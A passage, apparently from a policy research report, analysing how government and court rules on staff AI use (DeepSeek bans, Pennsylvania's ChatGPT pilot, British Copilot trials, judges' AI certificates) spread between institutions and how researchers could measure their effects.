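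The effect of losing a tool could be studied in the same way. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that State, Treasury and HHS dropped Claude after the president ordered agencies to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Offices that had built their work around Claude lost far more than those that mainly used ChatGPT, so comparing the two groups' output before and after the change would show how much switching tools affects output.

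The terms of M-26-04 enter existing contracts on dates that are closer to random. Agencies should add them, where practicable, no later than the next contract extension, and many extension dates were set before the memorandum was known. A researcher could put the same test questions to each agency's model every month and see whether the answers change when the new terms begin. But vendors sell one model to many customers, so if a vendor adjusts its model for the first contract, every agency gets the new version at once and the researcher can no longer compare agencies with and without the terms.

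The NIH cap is a single national rule, but its effects can be compared across researchers because it restricts only those who would otherwise submit more than six applications a year. For example, researchers who averaged ten applications a year before the cap could be compared with those who averaged five. If, hypothetically, yearly grants per researcher fell from 1.0 to 0.8 in the first group and from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second, both groups would have seen a drop of one fifth, perhaps because NIH had less money. The cap would then have saved reviewers four applications a year for each researcher in the first group, without reducing those researchers' grants beyond the general decline.

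To limit regression to the mean, researchers should identify heavy applicants by their average number of applications over several years. They should also count applications by laboratory, in case a colleague submits the seventh. The groups compete for the same budget, so a grant that one group loses may go to the other, which would make the cap's effect look larger than it is.

Even a careful version of this study would show little about the effect of the limit on AI writing, because it took effect for both groups on the same day. That limit might also make the cap's effect harder to measure. If people who send ten applications use AI more than people who send five, the limit on AI writing affected them more, and part of any fall in their grants would be due to that limit.

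## US state agencies: bans, permissions and pilots

Each state sets its own AI rules for its staff, so researchers can compare states in a way that a single federal memorandum doesn't allow. Legislatures wrote some of these rules. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, counts 52 bills on government use of AI that states approved from 2019 to 2024. Governors and state technology offices issued other rules, including most of those in this table.

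| State and rule | Who is bound | What staff may use | Main reason | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2023 ban | Executive-branch agencies | Chatbots the state had already approved | Security and privacy risks nobody had assessed | Replaced in 2024 by a list of approved tools |
| California, 2023 order | State agencies | Tools that pass a risk review | To gain the benefits while limiting the risks | Apparently still the approach |
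| Pennsylvania, 2023 order | Agencies under the governor | Approved tools, after training | Better public services, with checks on bias and privacy | Over 3,000 users by August |
| Texas, 2025 DeepSeek ban | State employees and contractors | Tools that are not on a prohibited list | Chinese access to state data | Extended to more companies in January |
| Virginia, 2025 DeepSeek ban | Executive agencies and contractors | Tools by other developers | Security flaws and Chinese access to data | No end date |

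### From a ban to a list of approved tools

Maine's technology office, MaineIT, wanted time to study the risks of generative AI, so its *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) prohibited the technology for at least six months from June 21, 2023. The ban covered all state business, so employees could not use ChatGPT for work even on a personal phone. Agencies could ask for a waiver.

A state spokeswoman told Central Maine that the ban lasted three months longer than planned, which would take it to March 2024. But the policy that formally replaced it dates from July 19, 2024. A researcher would have to find out what staff were told in the four months in between.

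The replacement, the Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy*, is still strict. Staff may use only the tools and uses on an internal list, and a person must review the output before anyone acts on it. How much of a text AI may write depends on the audience. AI may help with the first draft of a press release if it contributes less than 25% of the text and the release carries a notice saying so. An email may be more than 75% AI-written if a person edits it and it carries a similar notice. Employees who break the policy can lose their jobs. However, software that the state approved earlier stays approved when its maker adds AI features, so AI use in Maine can grow without anyone approving a new tool.

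North Carolina is more open to public chatbots. NCDIT's *New State Policy Sets Clear, Secure Standards for Employee Use* (2026) announced a policy on how executive-branch staff may use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar tools.

California concentrated on what agencies buy. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in an order that generative AI "must be deployed and regulated carefully" (quoted in Kohler, 2025, *Technology Federalism*). Under guidelines that followed in 2024, a department's chief information officer assesses the risks of a generative AI tool before the department buys it. California also has a law on inventories and risk assessments of government AI systems. It is unclear how much the state has changed the guidelines since.

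Pennsylvania's order led to a governing board, which advises on AI policy and recommended a staff trial of ChatGPT. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026), another 6,000 employees were taking the training required for access. Staff may not enter personal or non-public information, and the state must tell members of the public when they are dealing directly with an AI tool.

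### Bans on one company's products

The DeepSeek bans of 2025 restrict a supplier rather than an activity. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular that January. Texas acted first, on January 31, with a ban that covers state devices and personal devices used for work (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*, 2025). New York followed ten days later with a directive that cited possible foreign surveillance and censorship (quoted in Tech.co, *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*). Its ban covers devices and networks that the state's technology office manages.

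Virginia's order, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), gives the most detailed reasons. It cites researchers who found an exposed database of chat histories and also found code that could send login details to a Chinese state-owned company. Staff had one day to delete the app, and agencies had a week to confirm that they had complied. The order makes an exception for public safety work. Oklahoma banned DeepSeek after a review of its risks, according to Government Technology.

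StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) listed 12 states by mid-April, and BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* later counted at least 17. BGR's count includes Pennsylvania, where only the Treasury Department had banned DeepSeek. A study that treated all of Pennsylvania's agencies as covered would therefore underestimate the effect of such a ban.

Texas has since added 26 names to its prohibited technologies list (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026). They include the AI developers Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, and the clothing retailer Shein. DeepSeek was still on the list that Texas Southmost College (2026) published in February.

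These bans don't always match the reasons given for them. DeepSeek also publishes its models for others to run, and an American company can run one on its own servers without sending data to China. Virginia's order arguably doesn't cover that use, because it names applications that DeepSeek developed. But Virginia also objected that users could easily get around the model's safeguards, and that objection would still apply.

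### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day

Pennsylvania's trial produced the best-known figure on how chatbots help state employees. In January 2024 the state invited everyone in its Office of Administration to volunteer, and it later invited staff from other agencies. Volunteers used ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version whose inputs OpenAI does not use for training.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) describes a twelve-month trial with 175 employees from 14 agencies, who joined in five groups. Officials hand-picked the first group to include a range of jobs, and it ran from March to May 2024. The other four took part between August 2024 and February 2025. Participants received a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and an exit survey in March 2025. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the state paid $108,000 for licences,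 training and support.

Participants were not timed, but in the exit survey they estimated that they spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes. If the 35 minutes covered all their work on those tasks, the same work would have taken 130 minutes without ChatGPT, which would have made them almost four times as fast. That is possible for some tasks but seems high for an average. Some participants may have counted the time they spent writing prompts but not correcting the answers.

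It is also unclear which days the figure covers. In a press release, Pennsylvania said employees saved 95 minutes "on days they used" AI. Almost half of those in the exit survey used ChatGPT only as needed. Someone who used it two days a week and saved 95 minutes on each of them would save an average of 38 minutes per working day.

Only 136 of the 175 participants gave feedback. If the other 39 saved no time, the average for all participants would be at most 74 minutes. The state acknowledged that people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys, and that its volunteers did not represent the whole workforce.

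Staff in the trial also used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 technology policies into 34, although nobody knows how long this would have taken without it. One participant asked it for court cases on a legal question, looked them up, and found that they did not exist or did not contain the law in question. Judges find the same kind of error in court filings, but here the employee caught it before it did any harm.

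The uncertainty hardly matters for deciding whether to buy licences. In August 2026, 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise licences at $25 a month each, or $300 a year. If an hour of staff time costs $50 (an invented figure), a licence pays for itself once it saves six hours a year, which is less than two minutes per working day.

The size of the time saving matters for staffing. Saving 95 minutes of a 7.5-hour day frees 21% of an employee's time. Across 3,000 users, that equals the work of about 630 full-time employees, while a saving of 38 minutes equals about 250. Governor Josh Shapiro has said the aim is not to replace staff, and an agreement with a union that represents 10,000 of them requires people to oversee what AI tools produce.

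### Two British trials

Two British government departments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and collected evidence from people who did not have it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 office staff who had licences from October 2024 to March 2025. The department surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without licences, sampled to match the users' grades and business areas. After adjusting for differences in jobs, demographics and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. An earlier trial with 20,000 British civil servants and no comparison group found a saving of 26 minutes a day.

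The British department's 19 minutes is a fifth of Pennsylvania's figure, but uncertainty about what it measures weakens the comparison. The department also reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, which add up to 51. Either Copilot users spent longer on some of the other tasks, or 19 minutes is an average per task. If it is an average per task, someone who did all eight tasks would save 152 minutes, more than in Pennsylvania. The British figure also rests on what people said about their own work, and the department had no data from before the trial.

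The other trial, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), also looked at output. About 70% of the 1,000 licences went to volunteers and 30% to randomly selected staff. For one week, participants kept a diary of each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About a third returned the diary.

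The department counted time spent using Copilot as lost if the output was thrown away or the task would not otherwise have been done. For example, it recorded a 20-minute loss if someone spent 20 minutes making a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that written tasks still showed small savings, but scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot and generating images about 30 minutes longer.

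Evaluators also watched six users and five non-users carry out tasks, and asked six other colleagues whether they had noticed any improvement in the users' work. They found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but with such small groups they could easily have missed a real improvement.

Several things could explain why Pennsylvania's result looks so much better. The state tested a different product, and its volunteers may have had more suitable work. It asked people in its survey for one overall estimate, while the business department asked about each task and subtracted the failures. Saving time also doesn't necessarily mean finishing more work. Someone who writes an email 20 minutes faster may spend the time on another task, take a break, or wait for a colleague's reply.

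### What volunteers do to an estimate

People who expect AI to help them are more likely to volunteer for a trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 1,000 employees. AI would save 200 of them 60 minutes a day, because they write all day, and the other 800 only 10 minutes. The average saving would be 20 minutes. If only those 200 volunteer, the average in the trial will be 60 minutes, even if every measurement is accurate. An agency that then bought licences for everyone would get a third of the benefit it expected per person.

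A comparison group can create another error if its members did not volunteer. Suppose volunteers normally spend 100 minutes a day on email, their colleagues spend 120, and AI would save anyone 10. Volunteers with AI then spend 90 minutes, 30 fewer than their colleagues, so the tool appears to save three times as much time as it does. The Department for Work and Pensions adjusted for attitudes to AI to reduce this error, but no survey can measure every difference between the groups.

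An agency can solve this problem by drawing lots. If 400 people volunteer for 200 licences, it can draw 200 names and ask the rest to wait. Both groups then contain about the same mix of people, so comparing their results shows how the licence affects volunteers. The agency would have to draw names from all its staff to learn how the licence affects staff in general.

Some people who win a licence won't use it. The researcher should still compare everyone in the draw, because people who choose to use a licence may differ from those who don't. If the winners save an average of 12 minutes and 60% of them use the licence, the average saving per user is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 minutes, as long as an unused licence has no effect. This calculation is far more reliable here than for the Canadian Federal Court's disclosure duty, which hardly anyone followed.

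The Department for Business and Trade came close to this design by selecting about 300 licence holders at random. It could have compared them with similar staff who were not selected, but it mostly analysed all licence holders together and asked participants to suggest colleagues for the control group. It did find that volunteers and randomly selected staff were about equally satisfied, which is mildly reassuring, though satisfaction doesn't measure time saved.

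An agency that wants to give everyone a licence can still choose at random who gets one first. Pennsylvania's groups started at different times, so those who started in August 2024 could have served as the comparison for those who started in March if the state had assigned people to groups at random and surveyed the later groups while they waited. With 56 people in the first group and 80 in the others, and assuming that daily time on a set of tasks varies with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, such a trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 29 minutes a day. It would easily have confirmed a saving of 95 minutes, but could have missed one of 19 minutes.

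Pennsylvania now has a better opportunity. If it randomly chose half of the 6,000 employees in training and gave them access three months before the rest, it could detect a saving of about 4 minutes under the same assumption. Massachusetts is offering ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 state employees in phases, but it started with its technology office (Mass Insider, 2026), whose staff probably use AI differently from other employees. In either state, researchers should also count finished work, such as applications processed, and have a sample checked for errors by someone who doesn't know which employees had AI.

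### Whether a ban moves AI use to personal phones

A state can block a website on its own network, but it can't see what an employee does on a personal phone. The bans also differ in how far they apply to personal phones. Maine's covered all state business, and Texas's covers personal devices used for work. Virginia's covers government devices and the state's wireless networks, so an employee who uses DeepSeek on their own phone over a mobile connection doesn't break the order, though they might break other rules on state data.

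Nobody appears to have measured whether these state bans reduced AI use or moved it elsewhere. Maine lacks even a baseline, since Tomic (2023), in *Maine Bans Artificial Intelligence Use by State Agencies for 6 Months*, reported that it was unclear whether and how much staff had been using AI. The closest figure comes from Pennsylvania, where 52% of participants had used ChatGPT before the trial, although the state had not yet permitted staff to use such tools. Many of them may have used it only at home, and volunteers were probably more familiar with it than their colleagues. The figure shows that many employees could have used a chatbot at work without permission, but it doesn't show whether they did.

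Network records alone could greatly overstate how much a block reduces chatbot use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff use a chatbot 1,000 times a day on state computers, and a block cuts this to 50. Recorded use falls by 95%, but if staff start using the chatbot 600 times a day on their phones, total use falls by only 35%. Those 600 uses may also be riskier than before, because personal accounts often lack the protections that a state can negotiate for its own accounts.

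Staff may not admit to using a banned AI tool if an honest answer could get them dismissed. One solution is to have each employee toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that the person uses the tool. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff use the tool. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, more than twice that of a direct question answered honestly. A state could run this survey before and after a ban and compare the change with the change in a state that has no ban.

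### Whether federal law could override these rules

In June 2026 Congress was considering proposals to override state AI laws. Phinney (2026) objected in *AI is changing work. Maine must be free to respond* that the proposals would stop states from responding to AI's effects on their communities. Such efforts mainly target laws that bind companies, such as Colorado's 2024 law imposing duties on developers of high-risk AI.

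They don't appear to have displaced any state's rules for its own staff. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but to exempt state laws on governments' own purchase and use of AI. That exemption would cover staff policies like Maine's and probably the DeepSeek device bans.

The exception limits only what those officials may propose, and Congress could still pass a broader law. Such a law would probably face a challenge in court, because the Constitution restricts Congress's power to give orders to state governments. Purchasing rules like California's are more vulnerable to such a law than rules on which chatbot an employee may use, because purchasing rules also affect the companies that sell AI to the state.

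## How AI-use rules pass from one court or agency to another

At least 17 American states have banned DeepSeek, and judges in Texas, Oklahoma and Hawaii have issued similar AI certificates. The later adopters may have followed the earlier ones, or all of them may have reacted to the same events. Only the former is policy diffusion, in which one body's adoption of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it. A series of adoptions can come from fully independent decisions (Braun and Gilardi, 2006). Diffusion is also distinct from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike (Gilardi, 2016). Most Australian courts now expect people to check their citations, but this convergence doesn't by itself show that any court influenced another.

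### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four ways in which one government's policy can affect another's. In learning, officials look at the policy and whether it worked. In imitation, they look at who adopted it and want to resemble that government. In competition, they weigh the economic effects of having a different policy from their neighbours. In coercion, a more powerful government pushes them towards or away from a policy.

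Shipan and Volden tested the four mechanisms on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. The table shows how each mechanism, tested separately, changed the odds that a city adopted a law in a given year. (The odds are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting.)

| Mechanism | Situation | Odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Other cities' laws cover 10 percentage points more of the state's population | 49% higher |
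| Competition | The nearby population without the law is one standard deviation larger, relative to the city's own | 33% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state forbids cities to pass such laws | 94% lower |

In a calculation that included all four, a law in the nearest bigger city multiplied the odds by only about 1.6. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities, including the bigger neighbour. Imitation also faded fastest. Its measured effect fell by nearly half when the calculation used the bigger city's position two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

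Australia has the best example of institutions learning from existing AI-use rules. The Federal Court of Australia watched other courts before issuing its practice note, which cites the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The commission had drawn on a survey of how many lawyers had read the existing guidelines. The survey is evidence of how a policy performed, though it measured awareness of the guidelines, not fabricated citations.

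In their study of antismoking laws, Shipan and Volden had no direct evidence of what officials knew, so they measured officials' opportunity to learn by how many people in the state already lived under such a law. They defend this measure on the grounds that later research found that the laws worked and cities seldom repealed them. Neither reason applies to AI-use rules, because nobody has shown that they work and some judges have already dropped them. A researcher who used the same measure for AI-use rules would risk calling any spread of them learning.

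The judges who adopted Judge Starr's certificate within five months are the clearest candidates for imitation, because it had hardly any track record by then. But they may have copied it to save drafting time rather than to resemble Starr.

Competition is mostly absent among courts. A court loses nothing when its neighbour has a milder AI rule, unlike a state without a lottery, which loses money when its residents buy tickets across the border. Hardly anyone would choose a court to avoid an AI certificate that takes minutes when a patent suit takes years, although a district that is popular for such suits could in theory lose cases to Delaware, where Sidley found no AI disclosure rule. Shipan and Volden also count the gains from uniformity under competition, and these are more relevant to courts. Differing rules burden lawyers who work across Australian state borders, which gives courts a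 reason to match each other.

AI rules often spread to agencies by coercion. The White House budget office told federal agencies to publish compliance plans and apply safeguards to high-impact AI, and they had little choice. Immigration judges in the United States need management's approval to issue an order on AI use. A higher body's rule can also make local rules unnecessary, as state antismoking laws did for cities. A researcher who counted only individual judges' orders might find few in Connecticut and conclude that its judges weren't interested in AI, when a statewide rule already covers them.

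### The chance of adopting in a given year

Political scientists usually study diffusion with event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a body that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given year. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, applied it to American state lotteries. They recorded whether each state adopted a lottery in each year from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first, and dropped states from the data once they had adopted. The states that have not yet adopted are the "risk set", and the chance that a given state in that set adopts in a given year is the "hazard rate". Adoptions were rare, at about 3% of roughly 900 state-years.

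Berry and Berry used a method called probit. Many later studies, including Shipan and Volden's, use the logarithm of the odds instead:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × (neighbours with the rule) + c × (own traits)

Here p is the hazard rate. A court's own traits might include its share of self-represented litigants or a recent scandal. If b is above zero, a court becomes more likely to adopt a rule as more of its neighbours do.

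Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court with no adopting neighbours has a 10% chance of adopting a rule each year, and that b is 0.3. The court's odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. Each adopting neighbour multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. One such neighbour raises the odds to 0.150, a 13% chance, and three raise them to 0.273, a 21% chance. Within five years, the court with no adopting neighbours has a 41% chance of having a rule, and the court with three has a 70% chance.

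Berry and Berry found that neighbours' influence on whether a state adopted a lottery depended on the state's own circumstances. In an election year, a state in poor financial health had a predicted 2.1% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbour had one, and a 10.0% chance if three did. In the year after an election, for a state with average finances, having three neighbours with lotteries raised the predicted chance only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Similarly, a court that has just received a filing citing invented cases may pay more attention to what other courts have done.

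Neighbours are harder to define for courts than for states, which have borders. A judge may follow colleagues in the same building, judges with similar politics, or anyone whose order made the news. Researchers who choose the wrong definition can miss real influence.

Judges can also drop a rule, as Judge Coleman did with a ban and Judge Fuentes with a disclosure requirement. Gilardi notes that researchers can also study the abandonment of a policy as diffusion. They would need a second risk set of judges who have a rule and could repeal it.

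### How a scandal can look like contagion

The first four federal orders on AI came within ten days. According to Ropes & Gray, Starr issued his on May 30, 2023, Baylson on June 6, and Fuentes and Vaden on June 8. The idea seems to have passed from judge to judge, though all four could have acted on the news about *Mata* alone.

A shared shock can mislead a researcher. Suppose 1,000 courts form 500 pairs of neighbours, and no court pays attention to its neighbour. In the first year, each court has a 10% chance of adopting an AI rule. A national scandal then raises the chance to 30% for every court that still has none.

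| Courts that adopted a rule | Neighbour already had one | Neighbour had none |
|---|---|---|
| First year | No such courts | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Second year, after the scandal | 27 of 90 (30%) | 243 of 810 (30%) |
| Both years together | 27 of 90 (30%) | 343 of 1,810 (19%) |

Having a neighbour that had adopted a rule made no difference to whether a court adopted one in either year. Pooling the two years would make courts with adopting neighbours appear about 50% more likely to adopt a rule, because such courts existed only in the second year, when every court was more likely to act.

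Shipan and Volden gave each year its own baseline, which accounts for a national shock but not a local one. If the same lawyer sends invented cases to two judges in one courthouse, each may issue an order without consulting the other. Berry and Berry warn that neighbouring states may likewise adopt a policy at similar times because they are alike. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* shows that much accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience.

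The pace of adoption also helps distinguish a shared shock from contagion. A shock should cause a burst of rules that then tapers off, while contagion should start slowly and speed up as the number of adopters grows. Hulle (2023), in *AI Standing Orders Proliferate as Federal Courts Forge Own Paths*, searched 196 federal court websites and named 14 judges and courts with AI guidance by November 8. So four acted in the first ten days, and ten more in the next five months. This fits a shock better than contagion, but the early orders received national attention, so later judges may have reacted to both the shock and those orders.

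The DeepSeek bans raise the same problem. Texas banned the chatbot on January 31, 2025, New York on February 10 and Virginia on February 11, and 12 states had bans by mid-April. Influence between neighbouring states was probably not the main cause, because the first three states share no borders and the whole country had heard of DeepSeek in the same month. Some states may still have followed Texas because it acted first or because their governors shared its politics.

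The contents of the state bans on DeepSeek could help show whether states copied Texas or responded to the news on their own. Texas banned DeepSeek and several Chinese social media apps in the same announcement. A state that later banned the same combination of apps probably used the Texas list, while a state that banned only DeepSeek could have been responding to the news. Researchers would also have to decide whether a partial ban, like the Pennsylvania Treasury's, counts as an adoption by the state.

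### An event-history study of state AI laws

Nobody appears to have published an event-history study of courts' AI-use rules. The closest work, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), examines what made a state more likely to pass an AI law in a given year. It covers 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. One version of the analysis dropped a state after its first law, and the other kept it in.

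Researchers found no significant effect on whether a state passed an AI law when a bordering state or one with similar politics had done so. States passed fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, possibly because lawmakers did not want to appear indifferent to jobs. Weaker evidence suggested that states with larger economies, and those under full Democratic control, were more likely to pass AI laws.

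The result for inflation deserves little weight. Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so their data include only a handful of inflation values. Anything else that changed nationally in those years could have produced the same pattern.

The missing neighbour effect is also weak evidence because there were only 27 laws. Suppose the data cover 50 states for five years, and half of the state-years had an adopting neighbour. By a rough calculation, a neighbour's law would have to triple the odds of adoption for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The study would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the effect in the earlier illustration, where each neighbour multiplied the odds by 1.35. Parinandi and colleagues also found no neighbour effect on which states introduced AI bills. That finding is somewhat more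 convincing because legislators introduced far more bills than they passed.

These findings may not apply to courts. State lawmakers think about the economy because a law on AI can affect employers and voters. A judge who requires a certificate doesn't have that worry or need a majority, and can copy a colleague's order in an afternoon.

### Shared wording as evidence

Text reuse (wording that two rules share) can show a connection between them that adoption dates cannot. Two judges who read about *Mata* may both decide to require a certificate, but they are unlikely to write the same unusual sentence independently.

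For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions with three model bills to look for reused text. Model bills are drafts that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. These three came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and, reportedly, the software company Workday.

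The study split every bill into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. A program then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. The study classed a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or more.

| Highly similar bills | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
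| Lawyers' Committee model | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday model | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC model | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total. Actual copying was probably more common, because this part of the study looked only for copies of three models, not for bills that copied one another.

Pham and colleagues suggest that critical press coverage may have contributed to the fall in bills resembling Workday's model. But the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months. An even rate of five bills a year would produce about 1.5 in that time, so a single bill is little evidence of a fall. A real decline is more plausible given that many state legislatures introduce most of their bills early in the year.

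The table also shows why shared wording can't establish who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four similar bills date from that year. The model's drafters may have borrowed from earlier bills. Legislators may also have added the model's language to their bills later, because the researchers compared only the latest version of each bill.

Two rules can also share a source that neither body wrote. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a template AI policy for others to adapt. Two cities with matching policies may both have used it without looking at each other's. A study of local AI policies should therefore first compare each one with the template, then look for shared wording that the template doesn't contain.

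The method needs changes before it can work on court orders. Many orders on AI contain fewer than ten sentences, so even an exact copy could fall below the threshold. Orders also tend to quote Rule 11 and name ChatGPT, so sharing those features doesn't show copying. Rare phrases are better evidence, and shared mistakes are better still. For example, the Fifth Circuit's notice on AI apparently cites the wrong appellate rule. If another court's notice contained the same wrong number, it would almost certainly be a copy.

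### Orders built on Starr's and Vaden's

Starr's certificate lets filers promise either to use no generative AI or to have a person check its output, and Vaden's order added a promise about confidentiality. Hulle read and compared these and other early orders, and found several that built on an earlier one.

| Judge or court | Main model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi (Hawaii), Palk (Western Oklahoma), Pratter (Eastern Pennsylvania) | Starr | Little |
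| Bankruptcy court, Western Oklahoma | Starr | Adds Vaden's confidentiality certificate |
| Padin (New Jersey) | Starr | Filers identify the part that AI drafted |
| Cole (Northern Illinois) | Baylson | Little; the order covers research as well as drafting |

Six of the ten judges and courts that Hulle named besides the first four built on an earlier order. Hulle concluded that most courts wrote their own orders and that no template had emerged. That is right about word-for-word copying, but a study that counted only exact copies would miss some of the influence of earlier orders.

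Padin's addition may not be original either. Vaden's order already required filers to identify all text that AI helped to draft, so Padin may have combined Starr's order with Vaden's, as the Oklahoma bankruptcy court did. But a judge could easily think of that requirement independently, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

People who compare orders by eye can also overstate how similar they are. Hulle wrote that Kobayashi's order mirrored Starr's, but the version Law360 quoted requires filers to name the AI tool, which Starr's original certificate did not. Only a comparison of the dated texts could show whether Kobayashi later changed the order or the two orders always differed.

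Distance hardly mattered in this family of rules. Pratter served in the same district as Baylson but followed a judge in Texas, and Cole, who sits in the same district as Fuentes, followed Baylson in Philadelphia. An event-history study that defined neighbours as judges in the same district would have missed both links. The only possible borrowing within a district was between Palk and the bankruptcy court, but each may have borrowed directly from Starr.

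The idea may also have spread to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Starr's. The certificate that the Fifth Circuit proposed and then rejected had the same two options as Starr's. Starr wanted AI text "checked for accuracy", and the appeals court wanted it "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". A program that compares sentences might miss this similarity because the wording differs. The appeals judges probably knew of Starr's order, since it had made national news, but the similarity doesn't prove that they used it.

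A copied order does not change when the original does. Starr's form now requires checks of quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis, which the 2023 version did not mention. Judges who copied that version would have to notice the change and amend their own orders to match it.

### Adoption by reference in New South Wales

In New South Wales, the District Court's rules on AI use change automatically when the Supreme Court amends its own. On December 18, 2024, the District Court's chief judge signed a two-sentence practice note. The first sentence adopts the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 "in its current form and as it may from time to time be amended", and the second sets February 3, 2025 as the starting date.

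The last part of that formula mattered almost at once. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) attached the Supreme Court's text of November 21, which the Supreme Court replaced on January 28 after comments from lawyers. The later copy, the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), attaches the new text below the same December signature, so the District Court began with a rule that its chief judge had not seen when signing.

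In one of the changes, the Supreme Court of NSW added the word "solely" to the clause on checking citations, which now forbids only checks done entirely with AI. The change applied to lawyers in the District Court on the same day, without any further decision by that court.

The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales instead issued its own full text, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*. LSJ, a journal for the state's lawyers, called it "near-identical" to the Supreme Court's November note. It took effect on February 3, and a replacement followed on February 12, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Land and Environment Court Practice Note* (2025). The court presumably replaced it to match the January changes. If so, lawyers had to follow slightly different rules in the two courts for nine days.

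The Local Court of New South Wales acted later than the District Court. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated December 12, 2025, uses the District Court's formula, so any new version of SC Gen 23 will apply there too. Adopting the note then carried little risk, even though Chief Justice Bell had opened a review of it the month before and it might soon change. The delay suggests that the Supreme Court did not force the lower courts to adopt its note.

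By March 2026, the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession listed six other courts and tribunals in the state that had adopted SC Gen 23. Each adoption was a separate decision, so a diffusion study would be right to count six. But if the Supreme Court now relaxes its ban on AI in affidavits, the rule will change on the same day in every court that adopted the note by reference. An event-history analysis that treated those changes as separate decisions would wrongly find very strong contagion, because only the Supreme Court would have made a decision.

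Adoption by reference also spreads mistakes. If an amendment is badly drafted, lawyers in every adopting court must follow it until the Supreme Court corrects it. The note may also be less suited to some courts, such as local courts, where people without lawyers bring many small cases.

The District Court and the Local Court have the same rule, but it began almost a year earlier in the District Court. Researchers could see what the rule changed by comparing the two courts' filings in 2025 with those from before February 2025. Differences in wording, which complicate comparisons between American judges, would not be a problem. Researchers would have to match similar disputes, because the two courts hear different kinds of case.

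In India, a high court can set a rule for all the district courts in its state. The High Court of Kerala did so in July 2025, with a policy that limits judges and staff to approved AI tools and forbids them to use AI to decide cases. Kerala's district judges had to comply, which makes this coercion in Shipan and Volden's terms. The high court has no such power over high courts in other states, and it is unclear how far they have followed its example. A similar policy elsewhere would not show that Kerala had influenced it, because judges across India have read the same news about invented cases. Distinctive wording from Kerala's policy, or a direct reference to it, would be much better evidence.

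## Whether later adopters choose the rules that worked

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". He imagined one state trying a policy while the others watched and copied it if it succeeded. Governments do sometimes copy policies that succeeded, but they first have to find out which ones did. The AI orders that followed *Mata* spread within months, before anybody could have known whether they worked.

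### Why governments may experiment too little

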